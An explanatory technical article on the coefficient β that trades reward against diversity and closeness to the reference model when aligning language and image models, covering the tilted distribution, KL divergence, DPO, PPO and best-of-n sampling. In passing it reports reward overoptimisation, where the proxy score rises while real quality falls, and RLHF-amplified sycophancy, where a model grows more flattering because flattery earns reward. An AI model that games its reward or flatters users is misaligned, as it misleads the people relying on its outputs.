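# Reward strength in the alignment of generative models: the coefficient that trades reward against diversity

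## Reward, reference model and coefficient: the basic terms

A generative model produces text, images or other data by drawing random samples. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of existing material. They then usually align it, which means adjusting it so that more of its outputs are what people want, as measured by a numerical score called the reward. As high-reward outputs become more common, the range of outputs tends to shrink. In most methods a single number, the coefficient β, sets the balance between moving the model toward higher reward and keeping it close to what it was before alignment.

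In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tuned a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, for reward without any constraint. The reward came from PickScore, a neural network that rates images according to human preferences. They gave the original and tuned models the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", using the same six random seeds for each. A seed fixes the random numbers that sampling starts from, so a new seed normally gives a new picture. The original model's six images differ in pose and background, while the tuned model's earn high rewards but have almost none of that variation. This is usually called mode collapse, in which the outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer although other kinds are equally good.

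### How a model defines a distribution over outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the sampler draws one, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next step. Multiplying the probabilities of all the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The network therefore defines a distribution over complete responses, and alignment changes this distribution. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the model as a "policy" (the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions), which takes a prompt and generates a response for someone or something to assess. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each update in ordinary instruction tuning concerns the next token, whereas reinforcement learning from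 human feedback works on the whole response, with a training signal that indicates which responses are better without prescribing one.

Image models mostly work by denoising. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) sets out the procedure for a flow model. Sampling starts at time t = 1 with an image of pure random noise. The network looks at the current noisy image, the time and the prompt, and outputs a direction v, which points away from the average of all the clean images that could lie under that noise. The sampler takes a small step against v, and so toward that average, because t is falling and t_next − t is negative:

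x_next = x + (t_next − t) · v(x, t, prompt)

After enough of these steps, t reaches 0 and the noise has become a picture. The starting noise is the only source of randomness in this procedure, though some diffusion samplers also add fresh noise along the way. If every seed produces nearly the same astronaut, the tuned network is mapping almost all starting noise to nearly the same picture.

### Rewards, learned and checked

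The reward r assigns a number to each output, given its prompt. It often comes from a reward model such as PickScore, a network trained on human choices between alternatives. Jena and colleagues note that most image reward models trained on large preference datasets reach at best 65–70% accuracy on validation data, where guessing between two images would give 50%. Because reward models are imprecise, people distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, from the true reward, the quality it is meant to measure. Lambert calls the reward signal in human-feedback training at best a proxy and says it is prone to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality has begun to fall.

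A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running the generated code or comparing the final number with the known answer to a maths problem. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect answer earns 0. Every correct answer therefore earns the same reward, whether its method is common or unusual.

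### KL divergence and the objective

The model before alignment is the reference model, written p_ref, and p is the model under training. KL divergence measures how far p has moved:

KL(p || p_ref) = average over outputs x drawn from p of [log p(x) − log p_ref(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the aligned model from the reference model is the average, over outputs drawn from the aligned model, of the log ratio of each output's probability under the aligned model to its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

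Suppose the reference model can produce only four pictures, A to D, each with probability 1/4. A tuned model that always produces A diverges from the reference by log 1 − log(1/4) = 1.39 nats. GX-Chen and colleagues call this divergence, which averages over outputs sampled from the tuned model, the reverse KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL, which averages over outputs sampled from the reference. The forward KL is infinite here because the tuned model gives zero probability to three pictures that the reference produces. The reverse KL is the usual choice, and it stays finite even when the tuned model collapses to a single output.

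The standard objective is then:

maximise E[r] − β KL(p || p_ref)

E[r] is the average reward of outputs drawn from the model. The objective subtracts a penalty from this average, equal to β times the model's distance from the reference model in nats. Moving one nat further from the reference model therefore improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than β.

If picture A has a reward of 0.9 and the other three have 0.8, always drawing A raises the average reward from 0.825 to 0.9, a gain of 0.075, but incurs a penalty of 1.39β. With β = 1, the objective falls by about 1.31, so the collapsed model scores far worse than the untouched one. With β = 0.01, the objective rises by about 0.06, so the collapsed model scores better, even though the pictures are the same and A is barely better than the rest.

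As β grows, the penalty for drifting from the reference model outweighs any gain in reward, and the optimal model approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, only reward matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) derive in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, provided there is only one. Jena and colleagues prove the same for the objective with no penalty. They add that if several outputs tie for the top score, any division of the probability among them is optimal, including giving it all to one.

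Between the extremes, the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that for any β above zero, this optimum gives some probability to every output the reference can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only in a narrow sense, because an output with a probability of one in a billion would almost never appear in samples.

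The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, so developers of image models usually penalise the squared difference between the two networks' predictions at each denoising step instead. With suitable weights, this penalty is an upper bound on the KL divergence. But Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that it also penalises changes in the route from noise to image even when the finished images stay the same.

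### Letters, scales and temperature

Papers use different letters for the weight on the KL penalty. Liu, Passaro and GX-Chen, each with their colleagues, write β, Jena and colleagues write λ, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses τ. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses λ for 1/β, so a large λ there means a strong reward, whereas in Jena and colleagues it means a strong penalty. Liu and colleagues and Passaro and colleagues also use λ, but for the weight on an additional diversity or distribution term. In the algorithm of Passaro and colleagues, 1/α multiplies the reward signal. From here on, β means the weight on the KL penalty, whatever letter the source uses, and reward strength means 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker reward.

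The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward and β by ten makes the whole objective ten times larger but leaves its optimum unchanged. The useful range of the coefficient can also change when the reward stays the same. When Jena and colleagues tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore, the larger model gave good images at a coefficient of 10, while the smaller one broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

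Sampling temperature is a different control from β, though its effects can look similar. A language-model sampler with temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. Low temperature shifts probability towards the tokens the model already favoured, without using the reward. In the example of the four pictures, sharpening the reference model's equal probabilities in this way would leave each picture at 1/4, while a small β would move nearly all the probability to A.

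### Measuring diversity

Entropy, the textbook measure of diversity, is minus the average log-probability of the model's own outputs. It is 1.39 nats for the four equally likely pictures and zero for the model that always draws A. For real models, entropy can be high while the content barely varies, because two essays that differ in one comma count as separate outcomes.

Most studies therefore generate many outputs for one prompt and average the distance between all pairs. For images, the distance often comes from DreamSim, a network trained to agree with human judgments of visual similarity. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar-looking images have nearby embeddings. Liu and colleagues use 40 prompts with 40 images each and average the squared distance. Passaro and colleagues use 64 images per prompt and the cosine distance, which is one minus the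 cosine similarity. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two papers' figures are not on the same scale.

The same method works for text, using embeddings from a language network or counts of shared word sequences. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that diversity alone is trivial to obtain, since random tokens are as diverse as text can be. When they varied the sampling temperature of three Llama 3.1 models on open-ended programming tasks, the untuned base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, but very few of its programs were valid. Their own measure counts only programs that run without error, and treats two programs as different only if they return different results on the same test inputs.

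Recall measures how much of the reference model's output the tuned model still covers. To compute it, Jena and colleagues draw a sphere around the embedding of each image from the tuned model, extending to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Recall is the share of the reference model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. A value of 1 means that the tuned model still covers every reference image in the sample.

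For problems with a checkable answer, the common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half of the time. With ten attempts, the first model is still at 50% and the second is at 99.9%. For this reason, *SAGE* (2026) treats pass@k as a measure of coverage and contrasts it with pass@1. Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, because a model that solves every problem with the same method has a perfect score but no variety.

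### Why reward and closeness are poor substitutes

However good a reward is, diversity has to be measured separately if the reward scores one output at a time, because repetition is a property of the whole set of outputs. Sixty-four copies of an image scored 0.9 have the same average reward as sixty-four different images scored 0.9 each. Passaro and colleagues make this point about PickScore and a similar model, ImageReward, whose scores they report but do not use to judge collapse.

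Closeness to the reference is a more tempting substitute, and the KL penalty is sometimes described as if it were a diversity term. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows what it really contains:

−KL(p || p_ref) = entropy of p + average of log p_ref(x) over outputs drawn from p

Entropy is only one part of the penalty, and the other part favors outputs that are already likely under the reference. If the reference gives every output the same probability, this second part is constant, and staying close to the reference means staying diverse. But if the reference produces A 97% of the time and each of the other three pictures 1% of the time, the penalty for always producing A is 0.03 nats, while the penalty for producing all four equally often is about 2.08 nats. In this case the penalty discourages variety far more than collapse.

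Measurements on real models disagree in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested CADS, a sampling method meant to make images more varied without retraining, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its DreamSim diversity was 0.78, against 0.75 for the ordinary model, but its recall was 0.66. The images were more spread out but missed about a third of what the ordinary model produced. A model can also move far from the reference model and keep its variety, for instance by giving all its pictures a new style. Jena and colleagues call such a shift reference mismatch, and propose a measure that compares the spread of two sets of images regardless of where they lie. In language models, *SAGE* reports that loosening or removing the KL penalty can improve pass@k, though often with unstable training or a worse pass@1.

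### The reward-diversity frontier

Each possible model is a point on a graph with average reward on one axis and diversity on the other. The reward-diversity frontier is the set of points where neither quantity can be increased without reducing the other. Researchers cannot observe the frontier directly, so they vary a setting, train or sample a model at each value, and join the points into a curve. Jena and colleagues trained with eight coefficients from 0.1 to 50, and plotted the results alongside the original model, which has full diversity and low reward, and the model tuned with no penalty, which has the reverse.

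A method's own curve may lie inside the frontier, and measurements sometimes show this. When Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty to the tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, they traded reward for diversity: DreamSim diversity rose from 0.380 to 0.415 and the reward fell from 0.593 to 0.550. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adding the penalty raised diversity from 0.376 to 0.401 with no loss of reward. The run without the penalty must have been inside the frontier, because at a point on the frontier diversity can't increase without a loss of reward.

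Passaro and colleagues' sweep of β gave similarly untidy results. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the objects and arrangement that the prompt describes, and recorded diversity when each run first reached a score of 0.95. Diversity was 0.163 at β = 1, 0.170 at β = 2 and 0.184 at β = 3, against 0.302 for the original model. The difference between β = 1 and β = 2 is well within the variation between training seeds. No run at β = 4 reached 0.95. Only β = 2 reached 0.96 on all three seeds, although in theory a smaller β always permits at least as much reward.

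There is also more than one way to draw the curve. Liu and colleagues plot successive checkpoints of a training run, so their curve shows change over training at fixed settings, whereas a sweep over β compares separate runs. Both kinds of plot have the same axis labels.

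## The case for one coefficient: the distribution it defines and the frontier it traces

The frontier that researchers trace with sweeps and checkpoints has an exact theoretical version if the second axis is KL divergence from the reference model instead of measured diversity. Each value of β defines one distribution, and no other distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference has a higher average reward. This is the main argument for using β as the control.

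### Deriving the tilted distribution

The standard objective is E[r] − β KL(p || p_ref). Its optimum is the tilted distribution, written p*:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs drawn from the reference model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient β sets the scale for differences in reward. If one output's reward is higher than another's by β, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.72) times what it was under the reference model. A difference of 2β multiplies that ratio by 7.39.

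To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x) = β log[p*(x)/p_ref(x)] + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective makes p_ref cancel and leaves

E[r] − β KL(p || p_ref) = β log Z − β KL(p || p*)

Only the last term depends on p. It is zero at p = p* and negative everywhere else, so the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at p*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same result without calculus and states that it requires Z to be finite, which is always so if the reward has an upper limit.

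The rewritten objective also shows how far a model is from the tilted distribution p*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that reward minus penalty is a linear function of this distance, which makes it a sensible score for comparing training methods. At β = 0.5, for example, a model whose objective is 0.1 below the maximum is 0.2 nats from p*.

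Sampling from p* is much harder than writing down its formula, because a language model has to choose one token at a time, while the reward depends on the whole response. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the token-by-token version for a simplified model, in which each token depends on a limited context and the reward is a sum of local scores. The reference probability of the next token is multiplied by exp(local score/β) and by a factor for how promising that token's continuations are, which is the average of exp(future reward/β) over everything the reference model might write next. No one can compute this average for a real model and a long response, so developers train a network toward p* or approximate it with samples.

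### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with one of only four poems. The reference model writes the limerick with probability 0.4, the sonnet with 0.3, the haiku with 0.2 and the ballad with 0.1. The reward is 0 for the limerick, 1 for the sonnet and the haiku, and 2 for the ballad, so it is highest for the poem that the reference model is least likely to write.

At β = 1, the limerick keeps its weight of 0.4. The sonnet's weight becomes 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, the haiku's 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and the ballad's 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. The four weights add up to Z = 2.498, and dividing each by Z gives the probabilities in the table. The average reward is then 0.326 + 0.218 + 2 × 0.296 = 1.136. For a tilted distribution, the KL divergence equals the average reward divided by β, minus log Z, so here it is 1.136 − 0.916 = 0.22 nats.

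| β | Limerick | Sonnet | Haiku | Ballad | Average reward | KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 1.14 | 0.22 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 0.35 |
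| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0 |

The sonnet and the haiku, which have the same reward, stay in the ratio 3 to 2 at every positive β. The limerick's probability never reaches zero, but at β = 0.25 it appears about once in 800 samples.

### The same formula in physics, control and statistics

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. If we treat reward as negative energy and β as temperature, this becomes the tilt. (This temperature is not a language model's sampling temperature.) According to Dymetman, Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently found the same exponential form in control theory, for controllers that incur a KL penalty for pushing a system away from its natural behaviour. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the form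 back further, to information theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Dymetman remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimisation and diffusion guidance both draw on it.

These many rediscoveries show that the exponential form appears whenever someone trades an average payoff against a KL cost, but they don't show that KL is the right cost. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) is the best-known attempt to justify the penalty itself. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to get the posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, which makes p* the posterior.

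Filtering poems from the reference model can produce this distribution. The filter subtracts the top reward from every reward, so that none is above zero, and accepts each poem with probability exp(r/β). At β = 1, it accepts every ballad, 37% of sonnets and haikus, and 14% of limericks. The accepted poems follow the β = 1 row of the table exactly. At β = 0.25, it still accepts every ballad, but only 1.8% of sonnets and haikus and about three limericks in 10,000.

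Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the KL penalty is needed. Without it, the optimum would collapse onto the top-scoring output even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had explored every possible output. They attribute this collapse to treating the model as a rule for picking the best action, when it is meant to represent a varied distribution. The KL penalty changes the task from finding the best output to matching a target distribution.

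They also separate two decisions that training usually mixes together: which distribution to aim for and how to approximate it. A tuned model can perform poorly because p* was a bad target or because training never got near p*. Tomihari and Sato (2026) use this separation in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. Their reward is the log-probability that the model itself gives to a response, and tilting by it raises the model's probabilities to a power. They drew samples from an approximation of this target by a slow procedure, then trained the model to imitate those samples without reinforcement learning. With ordinary sampling, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 maths problems from 51% to 64%.

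The Bayesian reading justifies the form of the tilt better than it justifies any particular β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how much weight the evidence gets. A reward comes with no such model, which is why *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and p* the result of a generalised Bayesian update. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives limited guidance on choosing experimental settings.

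### What changes as β falls

Write s for the reward strength 1/β, and R for the average reward under p*. Then Z is the average of exp(s·r) under the reference model. Differentiating log Z with respect to s gives the average of r·exp(s·r) divided by Z, which is R. Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under p*, so

dR/ds = Var(r)

A variance is never negative, so the average reward cannot fall as reward strength increases. It keeps rising until every output the model still produces has the same reward. The reference model's poems have a reward variance of 0.41, so raising s from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.04 to the average reward. At s = 4 the variance is 0.08, and the same increase in s adds only 0.008.

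The price of that reward in KL follows from the formula used in the example, KL = s·R − log Z. Its derivative with respect to s is R + s·Var(r) − R, or s·Var(r). Dividing one derivative by the other gives the slope of the frontier:

dR/dKL = Var(r) / (s·Var(r)) = 1/s = β

The coefficient β is therefore the exchange rate between reward and divergence from the reference model. At the optimum, the last small step away from that model increases reward at a rate of β per nat, and any further step would increase it at a lower rate.

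The slope of the frontier also gives a reason to use the same coefficient on every prompt. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the KL divergence averaged over all prompts and finds that the best solution tilts every prompt's distribution with the same coefficient. If one more nat would add 0.5 of reward on a maths prompt and 0.1 on a request for a poem, allowing more drift on the maths prompt and equally less on the poem would raise the average reward at the same average KL. No such gain remains once the slopes are equal, as they are when the prompts share a coefficient. The drift can still differ a great deal between prompts, because rewards vary more on some than on others.

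### Why no other distribution does better at the same KL

Suppose that some distribution q is no further from the reference model than p* is. Because p* maximises the objective,

E_q[r] − β KL(q || p_ref) ≤ E_p*[r] − β KL(p* || p_ref)

The penalty on q is no larger than the penalty on p*, so the average reward of q cannot be larger either. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that the tilted distribution is the only optimum for a given KL limit. Dymetman proves the converse, that among all distributions with a given average reward, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. A developer can therefore fix β, a KL limit or a target reward, and each choice leads to the same family of distributions. For the poems, raising the KL limit above log 10 = 2.30 nats has no effect, because at that point the model writes only the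 ballad.

Yang and colleagues also show that any model close to the frontier must be close to the tilted distribution p*. If a model stays within the KL budget and its average reward is within ε of the best possible under that budget, its KL divergence from p* is at most ε/β. At β = 1, where the budget is 0.22 nats, a model whose reward is 0.05 below the best is at most 0.05 nats from p*. At β = 0.25, the same shortfall allows a divergence of up to 0.2 nats. Stronger tilting therefore leaves more room for models to differ in what they write while earning nearly the same reward.

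### Diminishing returns

The slope of the frontier is β, which falls as the model moves away from the reference, so each further nat of KL divergence adds less reward than the one before. Going from the reference model to β = 1 adds 0.44 to the poems' average reward for 0.22 nats, or about 2 per nat. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.25 adds 0.78 for 1.65 nats, or 0.47 per nat. The last stretch, to a model that writes only the ballad, adds 0.09 for 0.43 nats, or about 0.2 per nat, and removes the remaining 0.35 nats of entropy.

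The decline is guaranteed only when reward is plotted against KL. Against reward strength, the curve can steepen at first, as it does for the poems, where the variance of the reward rises from 0.41 to 0.44 at β = 2 before it falls. Gains that grow when a developer doubles 1/β early in a sweep are therefore consistent with the theory.

In experiments by Bai and colleagues from 2022, average reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite this result as something that the Bayesian account does not yet explain. Mroueh partly explains it by showing that if the rewards of the reference model's outputs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the gain in average reward is at most √(2σ²·KL), where σ² measures how widely those rewards spread. Quadrupling the KL divergence therefore only doubles the limit on the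 gain. Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can raise this limit, because it depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ceiling with an exact formula, in which the gain equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences between the tilted distribution and the reference. For the poems at β = 1, these divergences are 0.220 and 0.216 nats, which sum to the gain of 0.436. The square-root bound can be achieved when the rewards follow a normal distribution, although the paper calls it unachievable. In that case, tilting shifts the average reward by σ²/β and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is exactly √(2σ²·KL).

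### How close trained models come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the frontier before training anything. The formulas use only averages over the reference model, so a developer can sample responses from it, score them, weight each one by exp(r/β), and estimate the reward and KL divergence of the optimum. The method becomes less reliable as β falls, because a handful of top-scoring samples carries almost all the weight. The KL estimate from n samples cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

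On two language tasks, safety and summarisation, best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to this limit. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, remained well below it. The optimality proof is about p*, which these trained models did not reach.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a similar result from a sweep over β. Its training method, DAR, earned more reward at a lower KL than the competing methods on all three datasets. No model can earn more reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL from the same reference, so this result would mean that the other methods were inside the frontier. However, the KL values are not fully comparable, because the one reported for DAR combines drift from the initial model with drift from the current one.

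Image models show such gaps in diversity too. In *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, Ou, Si and colleagues (2026) aim for a tilted distribution at every denoising step and tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, a learned model of human preferences. The original model scored 0.237 on reward and 0.439 on DreamSim diversity. GRPO raised the reward to 0.268 and cut diversity to 0.322. One variant of their own method reached a reward of 0.272 with a diversity of 0.367, and another reached 0.282 with 0.292. The highest reward came with the lowest diversity, as a frontier would suggest. But the first variant kept clearly more diversity than GRPO at a reward at least as high, within the reported error, so some of the diversity GRPO lost probably brought no gain in reward.

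### Optimal for KL is not optimal for variety

These results all concern KL divergence, but variety can behave differently, as it does in the poem example. At β = 1, the entropy is 1.35 nats, up from the reference model's 1.28. Tilting moved probability from the limerick, the most common poem and the one with the lowest reward, mostly to the rare ballad, which made the four probabilities more equal. In general, weak tilting raises entropy whenever the reward tends to be higher on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. Stronger tilting eventually reverses the effect, and by β = 0.25 the entropy has fallen to 0.35 nats.

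This leads to the serious objection that the tilted distribution may not give the best balance of reward and variety. A model that writes each of the four poems a quarter of the time has an average reward of 1.00 and an entropy of 1.39 nats, the highest possible with four outputs. The tilted distribution at β = 2 is lower on both, with a reward of 0.91 and an entropy of 1.36 nats. The uniform model is worse only in its KL divergence from the reference, which is 0.12 nats instead of 0.05. A proof that p* is optimal for a KL budget therefore does not show that it is optimal for entropy, let alone for a measure such as DreamSim distance.

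Dymetman shows that tilting a uniform distribution gives the highest entropy for a given average reward, because the KL penalty then becomes a reward for entropy. Wang and colleagues connect this case to tilting a reference model by adding a second control, a power α to which they raise the reference probabilities before tilting. Using a single coefficient amounts to setting α = 1, which gives the ordinary tilted distribution. At α = 0, all outputs have equal weight before tilting, so only the reward distinguishes them.

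Defenders of the KL penalty reply, with good reason, that nobody wants the most varied distribution over all possible strings. Nearly every random sequence of tokens is gibberish, and a model at α = 0 would depend on the reward to exclude all of it. The reference model encodes grammar, factual knowledge and much else that no one has written into the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe KL divergence as a proxy for how much of the original model's general capability survives alignment. A KL penalty protects every property of the reference model to some extent, not only the spread of outputs that an entropy bonus protects.

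Mroueh makes this claim precise by using Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to bound how far the average of any bounded quantity can move. For a property scored from 0 to 1, such as the share of outputs that are grammatical, the change is at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats that is 0.1. For the poems at β = 1, the bound is 0.33, and the largest change in any poem's share is the limerick's fall of 0.24.

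*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the tilt changes the average of any property by exactly its covariance with exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by Z. The average rises if the property is positively correlated with this exponentiated reward and stays the same, however strong the tilt, if the two are unrelated. A model therefore becomes more flattering if flattering answers tend to earn higher rewards. Tomihari and Sato saw the same pattern when they scored maths answers with artificial rewards that matched the model's own log-probability to varying degrees. As they sharpened the model toward its own preferences, each reward rose or fell roughly in proportion to its covariance with the log-probability.

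The reply is strongest when the tilt is weak. For a property scored from 0 to 1, Pinsker's bound on the change in the average score reaches 1 at 2 nats, so it no longer limits the change. KL divergence adds up over a response, and an average of 0.02 nats per token amounts to 2 nats after 100 tokens. The bound is weaker for diversity. Average pairwise distance depends on two independent samples, which doubles the KL divergence, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it can change by up to √KL, and the bound is uninformative from 1 nat onward. The penalty preserves the reference model's strengths but also its faults, including any lack of variety.

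## Why the same coefficient appears in so many alignment methods

Developers can reach or approximate the tilted distribution by training a model with reinforcement learning, fitting it directly to human comparisons, drawing many outputs and keeping the best, or steering each step of an image sampler. Each method uses β or another number that has the same role. Some methods target the tilted distribution exactly, while others only approximate it, and the approximation often gets worse as the reward gets stronger.

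### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The most direct method is to maximise the standard objective itself. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the usual practice with language models is to subtract the penalty from the reward of each sampled response, so that response x earns

r(x) − β log[p(x)/p_ref(x)]

PPO then maximises the average of this penalised reward. Like other policy-gradient methods, it samples responses, raises the probability of those with above-average penalised reward and lowers the probability of those below average. Training stops changing these probabilities when every response has the same penalised reward. This happens exactly at the tilted distribution, where the shared value is β log Z. For the four poems at β = 1, the penalised reward is 2 − log(0.296/0.1) = 0.92 for the ballad and 0 − log(0.16/0.4) = 0.92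 for the limerick.

Ou and colleagues turn this property into a training loss for image models. At each denoising step, they minimise the variance of log[p_ref · exp(r/β)/p], which is zero only when the penalised rewards are all equal. They prove that if the samples come from the current model, half this variance has the same gradient as the KL divergence from the tilted distribution. The two losses therefore give different updates only when training reuses old samples.

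Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty thus has the right target at any β. Real runs miss that target because they stop early, estimate averages from a limited number of samples, and train networks that may be unable to represent it. This is consistent with Monteiro Paes and colleagues' finding that PPO and GRPO remained well below the frontier.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same target but needs no reinforcement learning and no separate reward model. It learns from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. The method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

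P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

If the difference is 1, people prefer a 73% of the time, and if it is 2, they prefer a 88% of the time.

A developer would ordinarily fit a reward model to the comparisons and then tune a language model against it. DPO merges these two stages by using the formula for the reward in terms of the optimum, r(x) = β log[p*(x)/p_ref(x)] + β log Z. Z is too expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and so cancels in the difference:

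r(a) − r(b) = β · (log[p(a)/p_ref(a)] − log[p(b)/p_ref(b)])

Inserting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the language model alone. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is an ordinary classification problem.

In this loss, β multiplies log-probability ratios, so with a smaller β the model must move further from the reference to match the same human preferences. Suppose people prefer the ballad to the limerick 88% of the time. At β = 1, the model matches this preference by raising the ballad's probability relative to the limerick's by a factor of e², or 7.39. At β = 0.25, the factor is e⁸, or nearly 3,000.

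Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on a task with a known reward, in which a model continues film reviews and a sentiment classifier scores how positive the results are. They ran DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, ran PPO with several KL targets, and evaluated every model every 100 training steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL value, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Since the two methods have the same optimum, the difference must come from how well each one optimises.

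DPO's optimum is exactly the tilted distribution if human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough comparisons to determine the rewards. The second condition is hard to meet. If a dataset compares the ballad with the limerick only once, and the ballad wins, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the ballad's probability grows relative to the limerick's, for any β. The data then imply no finite difference in reward, and β affects how fast the model changes but not the ratio at which it should stop.

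### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. It has no β, but n sets the reward strength. Setting n = 1 is the same as sampling from the reference model, and a larger n increases both the reward and the drift from that model.

The correspondence is exact if we replace each output's reward with its percentile u, the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher. If there are no ties, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is at or below a given u only if all n draws are, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies an output's probability by n·u^(n−1), or n·exp((n − 1) log u). This is a tilt with log u as the reward and n − 1 as the reward strength 1/β.

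The KL divergence is the average log of that multiplier over the selected outputs. Among these, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table applies this formula to three values of n. It also shows the average gain in reward if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In that case, the best possible gain at a given KL is √(2σ²·KL).

| n | KL (nats) | Average gain | Best possible gain at that KL | β with the same average gain |
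|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 0.97σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ | 0.43σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 0.31σ |

Best-of-n achieves between 91% and 94% of the possible gain here, so it approximates the tilt very well. But at large n, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

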